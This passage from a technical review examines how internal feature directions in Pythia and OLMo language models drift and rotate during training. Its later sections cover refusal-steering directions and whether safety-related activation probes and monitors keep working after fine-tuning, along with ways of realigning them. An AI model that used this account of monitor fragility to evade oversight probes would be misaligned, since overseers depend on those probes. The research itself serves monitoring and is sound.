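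The choice of comparison group also matters in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed features that were already prominent at step 1,000 and measured how much the residual stream changed. The table shows that change divided by the change from removing the same number of other features.

| Layer | Compared with features outside the hierarchy | Compared with specialised features from the final checkpoint |
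|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,105 times | 6.3 times |
| 11 | 1,999 times | 0.41 times |
| 17 | Too small a denominator to interpret | 6.7 times |
| 23 | 2,984 times | 1.2 times |

The early features had a much larger effect than the first group but only a modestly larger effect than the second. In layer 11, the late specialised features had a larger effect than the early ones.

Stecher and colleagues used a transplant test to check whether the early directions would still work in the final Pythia-160M. They kept the persistent features' firing strengths but restored their directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies perplexity by about 2.6. Deleting the features raised the loss by 0.90 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, so restoring the early directions was roughly as harmful as removing the features.

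The transplant can do more damage than deletion because later layers have adjusted to the new directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first feature's direction turned from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the second's ended at (−1, 0). Suppose the first feature fires with strength 2. The final network represents this as (0, 2), but the transplant produces (2, 0). In the final directions, that vector means a strength of 0 for the first feature and −2 for the second, so the transplant adds a false signal as well as removing the correct one.

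In this example the whole space has turned and the angle between the features is unchanged. The transplant would fail in much the same way if only the first feature had moved. Its failure therefore shows that the old directions no longer fit the final model, but not whether the features moved separately or together. A single rotation like the one *Polymorphism Is Rotation* fits between separately trained models would also make the transplant fail.

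The test also compares the final model with a very early one, from step 1,000, when the unembedding matrix was still reorganising. He and colleagues found a related mismatch in Pythia-1B by exchanging unembedding matrices between checkpoints. After the early reorganisation, activations from each checkpoint worked best with the matrix from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Transplanting directions from steps 10,000, 40,000 and 80,000 as well would show how long the old directions remained unusable.

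### Which persistent features carry the load

People cannot easily interpret most of the features responsible for the rise in loss. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label all 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M from the eight tokens that activated each one most. It labeled 32 with medium or high confidence. One of these responds to words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although" and "However". The other 19 respond most strongly to HTML separators, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and similar material. Many involve byte boundaries. Pythia's tokenizer can split an uncommon character into bytes, and a piece that does not form a whole character appears as a replacement symbol.

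| Features deleted | Rise in loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 with low-confidence labels | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |
| 32 with medium- or high-confidence labels | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |

Deleting the 19 features did about as much damage as deleting the whole group, while deleting the 32 readable features had no detectable effect. The intervals are wide, so the readable features could still matter somewhat. They might also matter only when other features are missing.

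Almost none of the measured load remains when the byte-level features are excluded, so the figures do not support Stecher and colleagues' argument that the result holds without them. The readable features do last through training, but this test provides no evidence that the model depends on them.

The labels of the 19 features probably also describe their effects poorly. If the features affected only 1% of tokens, an average rise of 0.91 nats overall would require an average rise of 91 nats on those tokens. The features more likely affect a large share of ordinary text, either because they fire there weakly or because the damage spreads to later tokens through attention, and the eight strongest examples would not show either effect.

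### The late reorganisation of Pythia-160M's last layer

Layer 11 is the last layer of Pythia-160M, and it changed abruptly between steps 80,000 and 120,000.

| Measurement in layer 11 | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active SAE features | 612 | 39 | 37 |
| Effective rank | 84 | 28 | 13 |
| Mean length of the activation vectors | 62 | 99 | 108 |
| Largest single activation | 108 | 15 | 15 |

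In layer 11, a few very large activations disappeared while the vectors as a whole grew longer. In the other three layers, the vectors became shorter over the same period. The remaining variance in layer 11 occupied far fewer dimensions and lay mostly in directions important to the unembedding matrix.

The SAE could no longer describe the layer. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. After ten times as much training, the SAE had 38 active features and its reconstruction did about as well as the average, so too little SAE training was not the main cause. The last three rows of the table do not depend on an SAE, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues had also found, using CKA, that this layer reorganised late.

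The collapse distorts another of the study's results. By the end of training, 64% of Pythia-160M's active features belonged to a hierarchy under the persistent ones, meaning that they fired mainly where a persistent feature, or another feature beneath it, also fired. Stecher and colleagues say the persistent features recruited them. But the share jumped from 45% at step 80,000 to 62% at step 120,000 because features outside the hierarchy disappeared. The number of features in the hierarchy barely changed, from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because of layer 11.

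Stecher and colleagues report that validation loss fell steadily through this period and so did not reveal the change. Other measurements suggest that small Pythia models got worse late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that the loss on text from the Pile eventually rose in models with up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the final one, and its perplexity on WikiText rose from 30.5 to 33.4. In models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the last layer's activations abruptly began to point in similar directions at about the time performance fell.

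This is probably the same reorganisation, although the exact timing needs checking. The disagreement about loss could come from different text samples or from the small number of checkpoints in Stecher and colleagues' study. The decline was not an accident of one training run, since van der Wal and colleagues used ten runs per size and found that accuracy on their tasks dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410M.

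The cause is less clear. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the narrow residual stream of small models, which limits how well the output weights can represent the many possible distributions over the next token. But in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M except that it applied attention and the MLP sequentially instead of in parallel, and its performance did not decline. When they trained it on less text in smaller batches, the effective rank of its unembedding matrix became much lower, but its loss still did not rise.

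Low rank did not always make the SAE fail. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M, in the middle of that model, reached an effective rank of only 6, yet its SAE still worked and the layer contained persistent features. The last layer of Pythia-160M differed in that it lost its large activations and moved towards the unembedding directions, but Stecher and colleagues did not intervene on either change to test whether it caused the collapse.

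## Whether the moving directions are one shared rotation

The drift that the feature studies found could be mostly a shared rotation, which turns every feature direction together and keeps the angles between them, or it could come from features moving separately. Neither Xu and colleagues' comparison of directions nor Stecher and colleagues' transplant test can distinguish between these possibilities.

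The most direct evidence comes from one pair of Pythia-70m checkpoints. A single rotation accounts for much of the difference between them, but it fits less well than rotations between separately trained models do. Shared rotation therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the drift after the first few thousand steps.

### Fitting the best rotation

To look for a shared rotation, one runs the same text through both checkpoints. Let the columns of X be the activation vectors from the earlier checkpoint and the columns of Y those from the later one, each with its mean subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings the two sets closest together:

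$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert QX - Y \rVert_F$$

An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles. It may include a reflection, although researchers usually call it a rotation anyway. Because Q leaves lengths unchanged, the distance is smallest when the total inner product between the turned early vectors and the late ones is largest. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, give the standard solution, which takes one singular value decomposition:

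$$YX^{\top} = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad Q^{*} = UV^{\top}$$

The decomposition pairs directions at the early checkpoint (V) with directions at the late checkpoint (U) that vary with them across the text. Q* rotates each early direction onto its late partner without stretching it, because Q* leaves out Σ.

Maystre and colleagues also prove how well a rotation must fit when dot products barely change. If the dot products between pairs of vectors differ by δ (root mean square) between the two sets, the mean squared distance after alignment is at most √(2D)·δ in D dimensions. For vectors of length 1 in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, a δ of 0.01 guarantees only that the average cosine is at least 0.84. Approximately stable angles therefore do not guarantee a close fit, because many small changes in angle can add up to a noticeable misfit.

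### Separating shared from individual movement

Once we have Q*, we can apply it to a feature's early direction and measure the angle between the result and the feature's late direction. That angle is how far the feature moved on its own, apart from the shared rotation Q*.

Suppose four features lie in a plane. Between two checkpoints, three turn by 30 degrees and the fourth by 90 degrees. If all four count equally, the single rotation that fits them best is 44 degrees.

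| | Each of the first three | The fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Total turn | 30° | 90° |
| Cosine before alignment | 0.87 | 0 |
| Angle left after alignment | 14° | 46° |
| Cosine after alignment | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The fit spreads the fourth feature's movement over all the features, so the first three seem to have moved slightly on their own. It would be simpler to say that the space turned by 30 degrees and the fourth feature moved another 60 degrees.

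A fit to activations also gives more weight to features that fire often and strongly. If the fourth feature had 1% of the weight of each of the others, the best rotation would be 30.2 degrees, and almost all of the fourth feature's individual movement would remain visible. But the feature would contribute so little to the total error that this movement would barely affect an average over the layer.

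The split also depends on features overlapping. If a layer's features were all perpendicular and stayed that way, one shared rotation could describe any movement they made, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can carry any set of 512 perpendicular directions onto any other such set. The test is informative because layers seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular.

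### One pair of Pythia-70m checkpoints

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* applies this method to layer 3 of one Pythia-70m model. It takes an SAE for step 3,000 and tests it on activations from step 143,000, with and without a fitted rotation. The score is explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where x̄ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0.

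| Activations | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| The SAE's own checkpoint | 0.907 |
| Step 143,000, unaligned | −0.86 |
| Step 143,000, after rotation | 0.73 |

Without alignment, the squared error is 1.86 times the variance of the activations. Rotation cuts this to 0.27 times the variance, compared with 0.093 at the SAE's own checkpoint. Rotation therefore removes about 90% of the extra error, but the total error is still almost three times what it was at that checkpoint.

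Some of the remaining gap of 0.18 could come from uneven stretching of the space or from features the model learned after step 3,000, so we can't interpret the gap as the share of movement that belongs to individual features. A new SAE trained at step 143,000 might also score above or below 0.907, but the paper does not report that comparison. The gain from rotation may also be slightly too large, because the fit uses centred activations. If the unaligned test did not correct for a change in the mean, part of the improvement came from centring.

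The Pythia experiments use 256 sequences of 256 tokens both to train and to evaluate SAEs, and the paper describes no held-out split. Overfitting the rotation is a fairly minor worry, since an orthogonal matrix in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and this sample contains 33.6 million activation values. The SAE's score is more likely to be too high, because 65,536 tokens is a very small training set.

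The size of the rotation gives a rough idea of how far directions turned. The distance ‖R − I‖_F between the fitted rotation R and no rotation at all is 16.81, against about 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The paper treats this as about half of the difference between separately trained models. In terms of angles the two checkpoints are closer than that, because the average cosine between a direction and its turned version is

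$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

or about 44 degrees. A random walk with Pythia's learning-rate schedule would have a cosine of about 0.19 between its positions at the same two steps. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the orientation of this layer was already partly settled by step 3,000. The test begins too late to show whether the reorganisation around step 1,000 was also a rotation.

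The same paper fits rotations between nine separately trained Pythia-70m models, using seven positions in the residual stream. Rotation raises explained variance from between −2.11 and 0.75 to between 0.85 and 0.99. The lowest of these rotated scores is still above the 0.73 for two checkpoints of a single model. Two finished models therefore seem closer to being rotations of each other than an early and a late checkpoint do, although the transferred SAEs were different. This makes sense if training changes how features are arranged as well as how they are oriented, and if separate runs end with similar arrangements.

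Earlier results also count against a pure rotation. Rotating a layer's representations changes neither CKA nor effective rank, but Diehl Martinez and colleagues saw large changes in CKA during Pythia's training, and Li and colleagues saw large changes in effective rank.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also repeats the checkpoint test on a two-layer toy transformer that tracks nested brackets. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, explained variance is already 0.90 to 0.95 without alignment, and rotation raises it to between 0.98 and 0.999. The fitted rotation is largest at the input embedding, where it measures 10.4, compared with about 11.3 for a random rotation. It falls to about 3 in the late positions. The paper concludes that drift is concentrated at the input and that the output weights damp it.

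That conclusion conflicts with the unaligned scores, since an SAE could hardly work at the embedding if the space there had turned almost at random. More likely, the data don't constrain the fit in most directions. The embedding has 64 dimensions, but the nine meaningful tokens and six position signals occupy at most 15 of them. If the fit turned the other 49 at random and left those 15 alone, the distance would be about 9.9. The same effect could inflate the figure for Pythia, where low-variance directions constrain the fit only weakly.

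### What explained variance can hide

Explained variance depends mainly on the strongest directions. In the earlier example of a layer with 500 common features and 500 rare ones, the rare features held about 1% of the variance, so an SAE that lost all of them would still score 0.99. Rare features could therefore have moved or disappeared even between separately trained models with scores near 0.99, and a score of 0.73 is consistent with much larger losses.

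SAEs can score high on activations that don't contain the right features. In the toy model, they explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Rotation could therefore restore much of the score just by lining up the directions of high variance.

Good reconstruction also doesn't determine what each feature responds to. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a simple linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions. Suppose we rotate the directions of two features by 45 degrees within the plane they span. Every reconstruction stays the same, but an input that used to activate only one of them, with strength 2, now activates both, each with a magnitude of about 1.4.

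Rotation does much less well on a stricter test, which compares firing patterns. When *Polymorphism Is Rotation* applied one Pythia model's SAE to another's activations, the average correlation between each feature's firing in the two models was below 0.08 at every position. Alignment raised the average to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the position, 15% to 51% of features then passed 0.5, the threshold that Stecher and colleagues used to match features. The paper does not report firing patterns for the two checkpoints of one model, which would show more directly whether individual features survived.

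A more flexible map also fits better than a rotation in other comparisons between separately trained models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines models that each learned a single language. A rotation reduces the mean squared error between their representations from 2.258 to 0.689, and an affine map, which can also stretch, skew and shift the space, reduces it to 0.439. The rotation is still better at finding the matching sentence in the other language, probably because it preserves angles.

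### Which parts of a transformer allow a rotation

A transformer still computes the same function if we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation R and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* applied random rotations in this way to a trained model of about 200 million parameters, and the loss barely changed.

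Normalisation limits this freedom to rotations. Models usually rescale each activation vector in the stream to a standard length before a layer reads it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that, after this rescaling, the next linear layer can undo a rotation or a uniform scaling, but no other invertible linear map.

For example, suppose training doubles the first coordinate of every vector, and the next layer halves it to compensate. Without normalisation, this would work. With normalisation to length 1, the vector (3, 4) should arrive as (0.6, 0.8) but arrives as (0.42, 0.55), which is 0.69 times the correct size. The vector (4, 3) arrives at 0.59 times the correct size. The error depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it. Changes in the angles between features are therefore more than a change of coordinates that the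 next layer can undo.

Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others, so LayerNorm doesn't permit every rotation. This is a small obstacle because it concerns only one direction. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, moves the subtraction and LayerNorm's learned scales into neighbouring matrices, leaving RMSNorm, which only rescales and so permits any rotation.

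*SliceGPT* has to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection between layers to use a different rotation at each one. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so a rotation that left its function unchanged would have to be the same at every layer. Researchers could test for a shared rotation by fitting one between the same two checkpoints at each of several layers and comparing the results.

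For the rotation to be shared, the embedding and unembedding would have to rotate too. Both are learned, so this is possible, but a token's input vector receives a gradient only when that token appears in the text. The vectors for rare tokens may therefore rotate more slowly.

Experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, show that fixed output weights can keep a direction from moving. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, several toy models had the same frozen embeddings and output weights, and a steering vector for bracket depth from one model worked almost as well in the others without alignment. The Pythia models tested had no weights in common, and none of the three vectors transferred between them behaved as it had in its original model.

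The optimiser affects whether a shared rotation happens. Rotating all the matrices together leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Plain gradient descent with very small steps therefore does not directly produce a shared rotation, although a net rotation can build up as the arrangement of features changes.

Adam can push in that direction because it rescales each coordinate separately. If the gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first update is proportional to (1, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), the first update is proportional to (1, 1), which is longer and points in a slightly different direction. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam treats two coordinate systems alike only if they differ by reordering axes or flipping signs.

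Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of the coordinates inside each attention head. Under Adam, the paired models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the models remained equivalent to within rounding error. The experiment only rotated coordinates inside attention heads, but Adam's updates also depend on the choice of coordinates in the residual stream.

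Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameters are randomly rotated, and worse still when more of them are rotated together. But the model itself does not need those axes. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, training reached essentially the same loss, and the stream no longer had unusually large values on particular coordinates.

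Results from Adam-trained Pythia may not carry over to models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that behaves the same way when the coordinates are rotated. But even these models are usually trained partly with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which standard Muon implementations still use for the embedding and output weights, according to *MuonIO* (2026).

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

Labelled concepts avoid the problem of matching SAE features. In 2026, researchers followed seven kinds of harmful request, such as financial crime and hate speech, through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each kind of harm by taking the average layer 15 activation for harmful prompts of that kind and subtracting the average for harmless prompts.

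The lengths of these directions changed substantially early in pretraining and then stayed within a narrow range. The angle between each direction and a direction for harm in general changed sharply by about step 1,000 and was then broadly stable until fine-tuning. But all seven directions kept turning, in nearly the same way. Their largest single shift came during the first round of fine-tuning on example conversations.

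A shared rotation would keep the angles between the moving directions stable, but they could also be stable for two other reasons. The researchers subtracted the average for the same harmless prompts every time, so any movement of that average shifted all seven directions together. Seven directions also constrain very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a rotation could fit all of them while other features moved separately. The researchers did not fit a rotation, and they left open whether a single map could explain the changes.

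They also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model, which refused 31% of a mixed set of requests with no direction added. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made its answers incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusals. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest but predictable effects, and directions from after pretraining worked much better. Because only six checkpoints were tested, the change could have come somewhat before step 100,000.

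The failure of the early directions is ambiguous in the same way as the transplant test. The directions may point the wrong way in the finished model's coordinates, or the model may not yet have learned a useful distinction. The second explanation is plausible because the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well even at initialisation, when they could only have picked up differences in wording. Aligning the early directions with the finished model's coordinates before adding them would help to distinguish these explanations.

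### Reusing probes, steering vectors and SAEs

A probe that works at one checkpoint may fail at a later one even though the model still represents the concept. Duan (2026) measured this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using linear probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal information. The probes stayed fixed while two language models went through 12 kinds of update. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations less precisely, it fell that much in at most 3.3% of cases.

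In a smaller set of 42 cases, retraining the probe restored a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also left the probes unchanged and used unlabelled prompts to fit maps from the updated activations back to the original ones. These maps repaired all 111 cases that needed it, while random rotations made accuracy worse. The threshold for a repair was lenient, at half of the lost accuracy, but average recovery was nearly complete for the two most affected properties. The experiment shows that an alignment map can restore a probe's accuracy, but not that the map has to be a rotation. Fine-tuning also changes a model much less than most of pretraining does.

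Another option is to build probes that use an activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples instead of its raw coordinates. Rotating the whole space leaves those similarities unchanged, so it cannot affect the probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) after fine-tuning on refusals, while similarity-based probes lost fewer than 5.

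Some probes keep working over long stretches of pretraining without any alignment. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly. One from step 200,000 of OLMo 3 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, while a different type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The paper attributes the first probe's performance to an invariant property of the architecture, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a moderate AUC and the success of one type of probe.

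The obvious way to correct an old steering vector is to apply the fitted rotation before adding it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* recommends this but reports only tests without the correction. Murphy and Brostow tested it between separately trained language models of different families. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer steering vectors for 300 others. The transferred vectors' side effects on other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. With the best linear map, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.85, and most of the improvement came from rescaling along individual axes. Allowing some rescaling may therefore help between checkpoints too, particularly early ones, where effective rank is still changing.

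More flexible maps are not always better. Maystre and colleagues retrained a film recommendation model on new data each month and reused classifiers that predicted genre from the original version's vectors. Rotating the new vectors into the old coordinates worked better than fitting an unconstrained linear map. Maps that work well on average can also fail completely in particular cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses affine maps to transfer steering vectors, which control the language of a response, between two Gemma models. It finds that the transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others.

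SAEs need the closest checking because they contain thousands of features, each with its own label. To reuse one, a researcher can rotate the later activations into the old coordinates, run the SAE, and rotate its reconstruction back. Explained variance then shows whether the SAE still captures the strongest directions. To check whether the labels still apply, the researcher would have to compare when each feature fires on the same text at both checkpoints, using enough text for rare features to fire many times.
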